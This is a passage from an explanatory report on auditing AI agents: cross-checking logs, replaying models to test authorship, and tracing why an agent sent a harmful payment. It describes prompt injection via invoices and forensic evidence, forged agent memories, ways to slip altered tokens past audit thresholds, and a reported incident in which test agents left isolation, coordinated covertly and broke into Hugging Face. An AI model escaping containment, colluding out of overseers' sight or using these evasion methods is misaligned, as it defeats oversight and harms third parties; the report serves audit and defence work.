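They therefore ran the test again with another company's model, GPT-5.5, after publicly committing to every rule and exemption. The program missed only one change and one omission, and it raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of those records, but these were real calls that SWE-agent had dropped. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers compared 199 clean records, from this test and the held-out one, with ledgers from unrelated runs, and the program flagged all of them.

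The tests produced no false alarms on 140 clean records, including those from the two harnesses added later. If the runs count as independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 sessions a day would have 200 false alarms a day to look into. The tasks were also short, limited to seven minutes each, and all involved code.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that the program wouldn't flag. The model found one gap. After the researchers closed it, the model failed in all 50 attempts of a second round. The stricter program flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, while the original had flagged none.

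Running the ledger adds little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the prototype stored 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

### What the ledger cannot check

A ledger of model traffic shows what the model and the harness sent each other, but not whether any of it was true. In the earlier experiment where a small program turned failed tests into passes, the false result entered both the ledger and the harness's record, and only the exit code exposed it. The agents repaired the code anyway in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, Claude, as examiner, correctly reported from the harness's record alone that the fault remained. When given the ledger as well, Claude wrongly reported both times that the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs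 prove little, but they show how a second copy of a false statement can look like confirmation.

An exit code shows only whether a program succeeded. If the harness changes a number in the last output of a run, the comparison won't catch it, because that output never reaches the proxy and the exit code stays the same. The comparison also leaves out the prompts that the harness writes, because there is no independent record of the harness writing them. For the purchasing agent, the record of what happened outside the harness should come from the bank or from a gateway that every payment has to pass through, since these are more useful sources than the local computer.

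The method also assumes that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers enforced this by closing every network connection except the one to the proxy. They still had to assume that the operator, who runs the ledger, was honest, because an operator who controls both records can make them agree.

The company that provides the model may keep its own copy of each call, which can be checked against the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in those runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and comparing the harness's records with the provider's copies gave the same findings in all 84 runs. A mismatch would have exposed an operator who had rewritten the ledger. But for the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

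Firms can't count on having these copies. Qin and colleagues point out that customers may have agreements under which the provider keeps no data. The interfaces firms use to retrieve records for compliance may also shorten entries or leave out parts of them, such as tool descriptions.

The second record's level of detail also matters. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an action that appears in the record and one that an auditor can reconstruct from it. If a gateway logs that the purchasing agent made one payment but omits the account and the amount, the gateway's log can reveal a missing entry in the agent's log but not a changed one. *Right to History* (2026) suggests using operating-system logs to cross-check the actions that an agent declares, but notes that they show low-level events, such as opening a file, without linking them to what the agent was doing. For a payment,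 the second record should contain at least the recipient, the amount, the time and an identifier that the agent's log also uses.

### Refusing to act without a record

A firm can make an action depend on its log entry instead of looking for missing entries afterwards. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call. The service saves its decision in a hash-chained log before answering. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error, and a client set to "fail closed" then refuses the call.

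Shaw subjected the service to 13 kinds of failure, such as crashes, network cuts and a full disk. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received had exactly one entry in the log. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the service could answer before the entry was safely on disk. Five database crashes erased the log entries for seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one per crash. Every chain still verified, because removing the last entries from a chain leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Shaw could detect the losses only because the clients had kept their own record of the answers.

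The log records decisions, and a decision to allow a call doesn't mean that the call happened. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the client received no answer. Another 4,548 answers, or 3.6% of all decisions, arrived after the client's two-second deadline, by which time a client set to fail closed would already have refused the call. An entry allowing the 48,000-euro payment would not prove that the bank received an order, so the auditor would still need the bank's statement.

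Speed is unlikely to be a problem for the purchasing agent. The service, running on a laptop, handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer. Reliability may be a bigger concern, since a firm that refuses to act without a record can't pay anyone while the recorder is down. By default, the product that Shaw tested lets calls go ahead then and leaves a marker that no decision exists. The firm has to choose "fail closed" to block those calls instead.

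The test also assumed an honest operator and an agent that sent every call through the service. If the agent makes a payment by another route, the service has no entry for it in its log. Shaw quotes an IETF draft as saying that "no check of records can answer" whether something important went unrecorded. This is true of a single log, but an outside record, such as the bank's statement, can still reveal the payment.

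Qin and colleagues propose a similar rule for model traffic. A server outside the agent's machine would record each request and reply before passing it on, and would stop the exchange if recording failed. This protects the record even if an intruder controls the agent's machine. The server would not record calls that reach a model by another route, and it can't verify whether a tool result is true.

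### Attested recorders

An auditor who relies on any of these recorders needs to know that the intended program was running, and special hardware can provide evidence of this. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where a program runs isolated from the rest of the machine. Phones use one to protect fingerprints and keys, and cloud companies sell this kind of protection as "confidential computing".

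The hardware can also prove to an auditor elsewhere which program is running, a process called remote attestation. The chip computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected recorder. If the two match, the program is the expected recorder, unmodified.

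*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) applies this to agents in a system called Omega. Omega's recorder builds log entries in protected memory, outside the agent's control. It logs when agents start and stop, which tasks they receive, their calls to models and tools, and the decisions of a separate component that enforces the firm's rules.

Attestation could help with completeness if the firm arranged the payment system around it. Suppose the protected area holds the only credential the bank accepts, and the attested program always saves an entry before using it. Then nobody can make a payment with that credential without leaving an entry. The hardware therefore rules out the histories in the proof where the recorder omits a payment. The auditor has to read the program to confirm that it behaves this way, and confirm that the firm has no other way to pay. The auditor also has to confirm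 that an outsider holds checkpoints, because the machine's owner could still delete entries from its disk.

The guarantee depends on the program, because a trusted execution environment will faithfully run whatever code it is given (*AI Identity*, 2026). If SWE-agent's recorder ran in one, the attestation would be valid, but the recorder would still drop the calls it refuses. A false invoice would also enter the environment unchanged.

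Attacks published in 2025 weakened trust in the hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes three (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) in which researchers attached a small device to a computer's memory. The first two worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5 and defeated the newest protections from all three major chipmakers, although it also required control of the operating system. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can run a different program outside any protected area and produce an attestation that appears genuine.

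Intel states in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type remain outside what its protections are meant to cover. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix. Schneier on Security objects that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves, another name for these protected areas, are supposed to guard against.

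How far an auditor can rely on attestation depends largely on who can open the machine. An intruder who breaks in over the internet can't attach a device to its memory, so attestation is still useful evidence against them. If the firm rents the machine from a cloud company, the firm's staff can't attach one either, though the cloud company's staff might. But if the recorder runs on a server in the firm's own office, the party under audit has the access that the attack requires. The auditor should then treat an attestation much like a signature from a key that the firm could have copied, and compare the log with the bank's statement.

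## Running the model again to test whether it wrote the message

The bank's statement can show that 48,000 euros went to the account ending 7731, but not whether the model wrote that account number. An investigator can test this by replay, running the model again on the recorded inputs. They need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), all of its input text, the sampling settings and the random seed. They also need evidence that these are the originals, such as a hash of the weights, published before the dispute.

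If the model produces the recorded order again, it probably wrote the order the first time. If it doesn't, someone may have changed the order, the recorded inputs may differ from what the model read, or a different model may have written the order. Replay can therefore help distinguish a tampered order from a manipulated model, though it doesn't show why the model wrote what it did. For example, if the recorded order has account number 7731 in place of the supplier's, a replay on the genuine inputs should give the supplier's number if a router made the change, and 7731 if hostile text in the invoice led the model to write it.

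PeerReview's witnesses rely on the same kind of rerun, but it works only for programs that always give the same output for the same input, which language models usually don't.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it knows. The serving software turns the logits ℓ into probabilities:

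p(i) = exp(ℓ(i)/T) / Σ exp(ℓ(j)/T)

T is the temperature, and a higher value gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The software draws a token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At temperature 0 it takes the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

In practice, running a model again on the same prompt often produces different text, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 on a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. The runs produced 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

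The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server handles requests from many users in batches, and it splits up long sums differently depending on the batch size. The purchasing agent's request can therefore get slightly different logits when the server is busy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about the serving program SGLang, also names batch size as the largest source of variation. Different chips and software versions add more variation. These differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

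### Making the computation repeatable

The arithmetic runs on the chip in small programs called kernels. Batch-invariant kernels add up the numbers for each token in the same order, whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 61.5% longer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the SGLang team later reduced this slowdown to about 34%.

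Repeatable computation can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed repeatable results forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels, and output fell by 56%. It proposes generating tokens the fast way, checking them, and redoing any that fail, so that the overhead depends on how many requests need repeatable results. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast kernels but pads each batch to a fixed shape. Overhead may also shrink when developers plan for repeatability from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and use, with minimal overhead. The purchasing firm could limit the overhead by asking for repeatable computation only when the agent may order a payment.

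The model wrote the order one token at a time, but an auditor replaying it can get the logits for every position much faster by feeding in the whole recorded text at once. The two procedures are mathematically equivalent but may add numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can change the logits. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the logits from writing a text with those from rereading it. The table gives the number of positions, out of 384, at which the two sets matched to the last bit. FA3 and Triton are alternative kernels for one part of the model.

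| Serving software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

An auditor therefore can't assume that a "deterministic" mode makes exact replay possible for every model. But a mismatch in the last bit rarely changes the token, so these figures matter mainly to an auditor who requires identical logits.

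The researchers proved that Vosti, their own serving software, meets a formal definition. Under this definition, two requests with the same prompt and initial random state, on the same model and configuration, must get identical logits and tokens at every position both reach, regardless of what else the server is doing. The proof assumes that the compiler for the kernels works correctly. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

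*AUDITA* is stricter and treats a replay as exact only if the server runs one request at a time and is otherwise idle. It warns that batching can change results even in batch-invariant modes. For hosted models, it repeats the replay several times and reports a statistical result.

### Recording the random choices

Even with identical logits, the replay has to make the same random draws. Serving software gets its random numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, the seed. In a common method, the Gumbel-max trick, the software draws a random number g(i) for each token and picks the token with the highest total:

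ℓ(i) + T·g(i)

With the seed, an auditor can reproduce every g(i).

Someone who can choose the seed after seeing the result could keep trying seeds until the model writes what they want. If that requires a token to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 50,000, it takes about 50,000 tries on average. Rerunning the model with that seed would then reproduce the false order exactly.

Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009), in *CSAR*, dealt with this problem long before today's language models, in an extension to PeerReview. If a node publishes its seed, others can predict its future choices. If it may choose a new seed after each audit, it can rig them. In their scheme, the node makes its random numbers in a chain that others can check afterwards. Leaving out some extra hashing, it works like this:

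1. The node and other parties choose the starting value x(0) together by a coin-tossing protocol, so that nobody controls it.
2. The node uses a secret key to compute x(i), the cube root of x(i−1) modulo a public number n.
3. It uses the hash H(x(i)) as its random number.
4. To check the number, an auditor receives x(i) and confirms that x(i)³ mod n = x(i−1).

Only the holder of the key can compute the cube root, but anyone can check it by cubing, so auditors can verify past numbers without being able to predict future ones. Generating a number took less than 20 microseconds and checking it less than 10. The node can still work out its own future numbers, so a dishonest provider could wait for a favourable one before running a request. But it couldn't choose a number itself and present it as the next in the chain.

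### Scoring each recorded token

When an auditor uses different chips from the provider, an exact match is too much to ask. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, instead measure how close each recorded token came to winning the draw. The auditor feeds in the recorded text, computes the logits, adds the random numbers from the recorded seed and calculates a margin for each recorded token t:

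margin = highest total − total for t = maxᵢ [ℓ(i) + T·g(i)] − [ℓ(t) + T·g(t)]

The margin is zero if the auditor draws the recorded token, which happened for over 98% of tokens in typical honest runs. Rounding differences usually produce small margins, while a large margin suggests that something has changed. Because the auditor always continues from the recorded text, one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons.

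The researchers tested the method on three open models. The table shows how well the average margin detected four changes to the hardest of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores cover only thresholds that give at most 1% false alarms.

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
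| Compressed the weights to 4 bits each | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored its working memory at 8-bit precision | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The honest runs here came from several hardware setups, and the differences between those setups hid the change in temperature. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change too.

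These tests concern changes that affect everything a provider writes. If someone altered one digit in a long session, that digit's margin would barely change the average, so the investigator should look at the largest individual margins. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar with a simulated bug that corrupted 1% of draws. The plain average missed one version of the bug, but a score that counted only the most extreme margins detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

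Without the seed, an auditor can still check how probable the recorded tokens were under the claimed model. This check can take five to ten times as many tokens and is easier to cheat. When the researchers compressed a model to 4 bits and adjusted its temperature until the average probability looked right, the check's detection rate fell almost to chance, though the margin test still worked.

### One changed digit

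Suppose the supplier's real account ends in 7781, and the log contains an order to pay 7731. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each digit is one token, the temperature is 1 and the order ends with the account number. The model had read the right number in the supplier's file, so a replay might give these invented probabilities:

| Digit | If the order ends in 7781 | If the order ends in 7731 |
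|---|---|---|
| Third | 8: 0.9998 | 3: 0.00002 |
| Fourth | 1: 0.999 | 1: 0.90 |

Everything before the third digit is the same in both versions and cancels out. The fourth digit's probability differs because the model has now read 773 instead of 778. The likelihood ratio is

(0.9998 × 0.999) / (0.00002 × 0.90) ≈ 55,000

The model was about 55,000 times as likely to write 7781 as 7731. The odds of tampering also depend on how rare tampering is, so they aren't simply 55,000 to 1. Suppose someone alters the third digit in one order in 10,000, choosing one of the nine other digits at random. The chance that tampering produced 7731 is then about 0.000011, and the chance that the model wrote it by itself is 0.000018, so a slip by the model is still the more likely explanation. If someone alters one order in 100, tampering becomes about 60 times as likely as a slip.

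The recorded seed gives much stronger evidence, because it shows whether the model had an unlucky draw. The logit for 8 exceeds the logit for 3 by ln(0.9998/0.00002), or about 10.8. Suppose the seed gives the random number 0.4 for 8 and 1.1 for 3. The margin is then

10.8 + 0.4 − 1.1 = 10.1

In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on one type of chip, Karvonen and colleagues measured margins above 1.93 for one token in 10,000 and above 4.28 for one in 100,000, though the second figure rests on only about four tokens. Rounding is still very unlikely to explain a margin of 10.1, and the seed rules out an unlucky draw. If the recorded inputs, settings and model are right, someone changed the digit.

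Serving software often discards unlikely tokens before drawing one, and the researchers give a discarded token an infinite margin. In honest runs of the same model, about 4 tokens in 10,000 also had an infinite margin, probably because rounding moved them across the cut-off. An infinite margin therefore isn't proof by itself. The investigator should also check how far the token was from the cut-off, and a 3 with a probability of 0.00002 would be very far from it.

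The test is much weaker if the model gave both digits similar probabilities. Suppose the supplier has just changed banks and its file lists both accounts, so the model gives 8 a probability of 0.51 and 3 a probability of 0.48. The likelihood ratio for that digit is only 1.06, so without the seed the replay gives almost no evidence of a change.

With the seed, the investigator can usually still tell which digit won the draw. But if the random numbers are 0.40 for 8 and 0.41 for 3, the margin for 3 is 0.05. About one honest token in 1,000 had a margin above 0.12, so 0.05 wouldn't stand out. When two tokens are equally likely, swapping the winner for the loser gives a margin below 0.12 about 6% of the time. An attacker who knows the seed can check beforehand whether a swap would pass. Lowering the threshold below 0.12 would catch more swaps but also raise more false alarms, and an honest session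 of 10,000 tokens would already produce about ten at 0.12.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A provider can save more evidence while the model is writing. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them less than small ones. It encodes them as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full layer over 32 tokens. The auditor runs the model over the recorded text and checks how many of the 128 values differ from the saved ones in order of magnitude.

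| Comparison | Values that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, different chips or software | At most 28 |
| Threshold for rejection | More than 38 |
| Extra instructions added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, but the researchers had chosen the threshold after analysing some of the same data. The result for changed prompts is useful for agent logs because a fingerprint from the original run might no longer match if someone deleted a hostile instruction from the logged invoice. However, Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt are much harder to detect, so an altered digit in the invoice could go unnoticed.

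A fingerprint doesn't prove that the model chose the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that someone can write any text, run the model over it and save a perfect fingerprint. An intruder could do this with the order to 7731, so the fingerprint is useful only if the provider made it when the model wrote the order and an outsider has held a copy since. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a working system that used TOPLOC and checked the sampling separately, for a model trained partly on computers its developers didn't control. The audits ran up to 100 times faster than the original generation, and the auditor could check a random selection of the work. A newer design, *TensorCommitments* (2026), considers attackers who change the prompt or edit the finished text.

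Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation would give stronger guarantees, but they are still far too slow. By the figures Karvonen and colleagues cite, proving a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights would take about six weeks.

### Closed models, missing inputs and perfect replays

All these checks on a particular message need the model's weights. If the purchasing agent uses a closed model, only the provider can run the replay, and the provider may not be neutral if its servers could be at fault. If the provider has retired the model and deleted the weights, nobody can run the replay, and the provider's copy of the original call becomes the better evidence.

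*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to identify a hosted model from at most a few hundred tokens of output, without access to its weights. The auditor compares the answers with those from a trusted copy of the service. This can expose a provider that is currently serving a cheaper model, but it can't show whether the right model wrote a particular order in March.

Providers also use shortcuts that complicate a replay, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. An auditor would need a record of how the software arrived at each token. Karvonen and colleagues outline a check that uses such a record but haven't tested it.

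A genuine record can fail this test if some of the model's original context is missing. Karvonen and colleagues compared five public services running Llama 3.1 8B with their own copy of the model. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, differed noticeably from that copy, probably in large part because they used an older conversation template and an older standing instruction. An investigator who reran the model with the wrong template could mistake the resulting mismatch for tampering. SWE-agent's saved records would cause a similar problem because they omit rejected tool calls.

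An investigator also can't repeat the agent's tool calls, since calling the payment tool again might send another 48,000 euros, and a web search might return something new. The investigator has to use the recorded results in the replay and assume they are accurate. If one was false, the model will respond to it just as it did before.

A forged session can also replay perfectly. An intruder with a stolen key and an open model could invent an invoice, run the model on it and sign the resulting order. The inputs, seed and output would be consistent even though the purchasing agent took no part. A match shows that the model produces this text from these inputs, but the investigator needs the provider's records or a checkpoint from the time to establish who ran it and when.

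Prompt injection produces no mismatch when the model is run again, just as in PeerReview's reruns. With the hostile invoice among its inputs, the model may give each digit of 7731 a probability close to 1, and every margin will be zero. The investigator can then be fairly confident that the model wrote the order, but still has to find the text that caused it.

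## Finding out why an agent sent a genuine but harmful message

Suppose the bank's statement lists the payment of 48,000 euros to the account ending 7731, and the provider's copy confirms that the model wrote the order. The agent is faulty, and the firm needs to know why before it can fix the problem. Replacing the model may not help if the account number came from a forged invoice, and a filter for hostile invoices won't help if the firm itself instructed the agent to pay whatever account an invoice gives.

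### Five causes and what they leave behind

| Cause | Example | What the investigator would find | Fields needed in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | The model copies the number from another supplier's file | Sound inputs, none of which justifies paying 7731 | Hashes of everything the model read |
| Hostile text in a document or tool result | The invoice contains a hidden instruction | The instruction, in something the agent read before the order | Hash of each document and tool result |
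| False entry in the agent's memory | A note claims that the agent checked 7731 last month | The note, with no matching check in the log | Hash of each note the agent retrieved, who wrote it and when |
| Another agent's message | The agent that reads invoices reports 7731 | The message, and the sender's own record of it | Sender's identity, hash of the sender's log entry, authority passed on |
| Operator's instruction | The firm tells the agent to use the account printed on the invoice | The instruction in force that day | Hash of the standing instructions, versions of the software and policy |

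Several causes can combine. For example, an agent might miss a false account number on an invoice because a false note in its memory led it to skip its usual check.

A hash chain records the order of events but not which event led to which. Even the "parent" field in Sharif's draft only identifies the preceding entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder adds fields for tracing causes. Each entry lists the sources the agent retrieved, with their hashes, the earlier tool outputs the agent drew on, and the versions of its software and tools. If another agent requested the action, the entry names that agent, points to the hash of the request in that agent's log, and records how much authority was passed on. These fields don't include the agent's standing instructions, so a firm would have to add a hash of those. Someone also has to keep copies of the hashed documents, because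 a web page may have changed by the time an investigator looks at it.

To test whether these fields help, the researchers planted failures in artificial logs and then searched for them. In one scenario, a hostile document led to a destructive action. In another, an agent acted on the wrong computer system.

| Question | Text search of a plain log | Search by field |
|---|---|---|
| Which safety check evaluated the destructive action? | 79 results, 1 correct (precision 0.013) | 1.0 |
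| Did another agent delegate the action? | 13 results, 1 correct (0.077) | 1.0 |
| What chain of events led to it? | No correct result (0) | 1.0 |
| Where did the agent read the test system's settings? | 2 results, 1 correct (0.5) | 1.0 |

The 0.013 score sounds worse than it is, because a person could read 79 entries in an afternoon. The third question matters more because the plain log had no links, so no amount of searching could rebuild the chain. The researchers wrote the queries themselves, ran each scenario once, and compared their system with a basic log instead of a commercial audit product. A perfect score here means the search found the entries the researchers had planted. On a real log, the same search would show that the agent read the hostile document before it acted, but the document might not have affected what it did.

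### Following the account number back

An investigator can begin by looking for the number 7731 in everything the agent had read before the order. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, define this search precisely. Let s be the value in question and a the harmful action. Then

H(s, a) = the outside records from before a that contain s

J(s, a) = the records in H(s, a) that the agent cited as its basis for a

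If both the invoice and a note in memory contain 7731 but the agent cited only the note, H has two members and J has one. If H is empty and the user's request doesn't contain the number either, the model may have made it up. But the search matches only literal text, so it would miss a number the agent read from a scanned image.

Neither set identifies the cause. The agent might have read the number in the invoice and ignored the note, or cited the note because it sounded more respectable. In the experiments that Yun and colleagues drew on, agents in a simulated bank had to list the inputs behind each action. Of 54 runs with hostile text in a document, four led to an unauthorised action that the researchers could connect to an earlier input. In all four, the agent's list for that action left out the input with the hostile text, though in two it had cited that input for an earlier step. These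 runs show that an agent's list can omit the input that matters most, but since all four involved the same model and task, they don't show how often this happens.

A more direct test is to run the model again with the suspect passage removed. If an open model gives the order to 7731 a probability of 0.97 on the original inputs and 0.001 without the hidden instruction, the instruction made the difference. If the probability stays at 0.97, the investigator can't rule out the instruction as a cause, because the note in memory may be enough to produce the order by itself, so they also have to remove both together. Ten suspect passages have 1,024 combinations, so they would test only the few most likely ones.

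The test is harder with a hosted model that returns only text, because the investigator has to wait for the harmful action to happen again. Yun and colleagues report one attempt from an earlier pilot. The action didn't recur in two runs with the suspect text or in two without it, so the test was inconclusive. If the original inputs produce the action in one run out of ten, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to show that removing a passage makes it rarer.

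### The agent's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator will want to read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this reasoning out of their recorder because its form varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

The agent's reasoning, where available, is more useful for suggesting where to look than for establishing why it sent the message. The model produces the reasoning in the same way as the harmful order, so whatever misled the model can shape both. If a purchasing agent believes a forged note and writes that it has already checked the account, that statement explains the payment but isn't evidence that anyone checked. Reasoning that sets out a plan is more useful if the log then shows the agent carrying it out, because the investigator can compare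 the two. If the reasoning doesn't mention a particular influence, that is only weak evidence that the influence was absent, since the model may not write down what influenced it.

### Forged memories

Agents often keep notes from one task to the next and retrieve the relevant ones before acting. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on these notes. The attacker must be able to write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plug-in or a memory shared with other agents. They add entries that look like the agent's own record of past decisions and describe a required check as already done. In the paper's example, a hospital agent imports patient data without checking it because its memory contains a record that an earlier system had already checked it.

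In this attack, the agent becomes faulty because it trusts a falsified record that appears to be its own. The log of the harmful action it then takes can be accurate and complete, since the false entry is in a different record. The agent received no instruction to skip the check, so a filter for suspicious instructions finds none.

The attacker can also add entries that cite the earlier false ones, making the invented practice look long established. The false entries then become the majority, which defeats a defence that compares entries and rejects outliers. Across three kinds of agent and three models, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against agents with no defence.

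Provenance labels, which state where each entry came from, didn't stop the attack. The attacker labelled the false entries as the agent's own and as verified, and the check accepted the labels. The researchers' defence therefore also examines each entry's wording and structure for five signs of forgery, which takes less than a millisecond per entry. It cut the attack's success rate to as low as 0% and raised no false alarms on 326 genuine entries, though with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 1%. The researchers haven't tested the defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Such an attacker could probably adapt, because the defence relies on simple rules.

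A label naming an entry's author is more reliable if the recorder assigns it based on which program wrote the entry. That would expose a compromised plug-in posing as the agent. But earlier research has shown that hostile text can cause an agent to write a false note itself. The label wouldn't expose this, because "written by the agent" would be correct.

A complete log of tool calls can expose a false note, just as it can an agent's false report of its own work. But if the note says the accounts department approved the number, the investigator has to ask the department whether it did.

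### Using a model as the investigator

Agent logs can be too long for people to read, so investigators increasingly give them to language models. The experiments on false harness records showed that both models and people often fail to notice altered records. Even when the records are genuine, a model may report more than the evidence supports.

Yun and colleagues tested this on 64 cases from the simulated bank. In one, a bill contained an account number, and the agent paid that account, citing an input called "in-3" as its basis. The researchers withheld the table matching "in-3" to a document. Without it, an investigator could establish that the number appeared in the bill, but not that the agent had cited the bill. Claude Sonnet, acting as investigator, still named the bill as the cited document, which was a correct guess.

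The investigator needed the withheld table in 28 cases. In 26 of them, Sonnet made an unsupported claim about the cited source, although in all 64 cases it had found every place where the number appeared. Of the 26 claims, 22 matched the full record, so a test that scored only accuracy would have counted those 22 as successes. In a dispute, however, the investigator could not explain how it knew they were true if the other side asked.

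When given the table, both models tested gave more answers that the evidence supported. Renaming the inputs didn't reliably help. An ordinary program with the same records handled these questions correctly, including reporting when it couldn't determine the answer. The firm should therefore keep the table, which takes up little space and contains no text from the documents. These questions have mechanical answers, so the results don't show how well a model would identify what caused an action.

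The evidence can also mislead the model. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, point out that the person under investigation often controls most of what the investigator has to read. In three demonstrations, text planted on a seized device made a model change its reported conclusion, write a file to the investigator's computer, and open a network connection that could have alerted the suspect. The last two require the model to have permission to write files or use the network.

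People may not see the planted text if, for example, it is white on a white page, but a model that works from the extracted text reads it like any other text. The examiner may then accept the model's summary without looking closely, because people tend to check automated results less carefully than their own work.

Defences against prompt injection mostly look for instructions, so they have nothing to detect in a planted false statement such as "accounts approved this change on Monday". But such statements don't always mislead models. Breitinger and colleagues cite a test in which comments claiming that some code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models.

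In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often text planted in security logs misled a model reading them. An intruder can plant text just by connecting, because the logs store the web addresses and user names they send. False claims of authority got a malicious entry classified as harmless 68% of the time, and 15% when the researchers marked the log's fields as untrusted data. Direct orders to ignore previous instructions never did. Summarising was the most vulnerable task. Text that imitated the log's own formatting produced a misleading summary 96% of the time without defences, and 38% when the model could only choose from fixed responses. The average success rate across all tasks and attacks fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the strongest. The logs were artificial and the only model tested was GPT-4o mini, which is old by now, so the percentages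 may not apply to current models.

An invoice that misled the purchasing firm's agent may also mislead the model that investigates the payment. The firm can reduce this risk by giving that model a read-only copy of the evidence and no network access. An ordinary program should do the searching wherever possible. A person should read the extracted text of the record behind each important finding, because hidden words are visible there.

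### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests came from ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

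OpenAI invited an outside inquiry, which produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock.

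On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 of these transcripts, most of which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writer of only three. A later search by OpenAI found six. The transcripts therefore covered a minority of the attack, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another 6 to a likely agent. An auditor can make the same kind of check by comparing an agent's log with a mail gateway's.

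With these records, METR could reconstruct much of the chain of causes:

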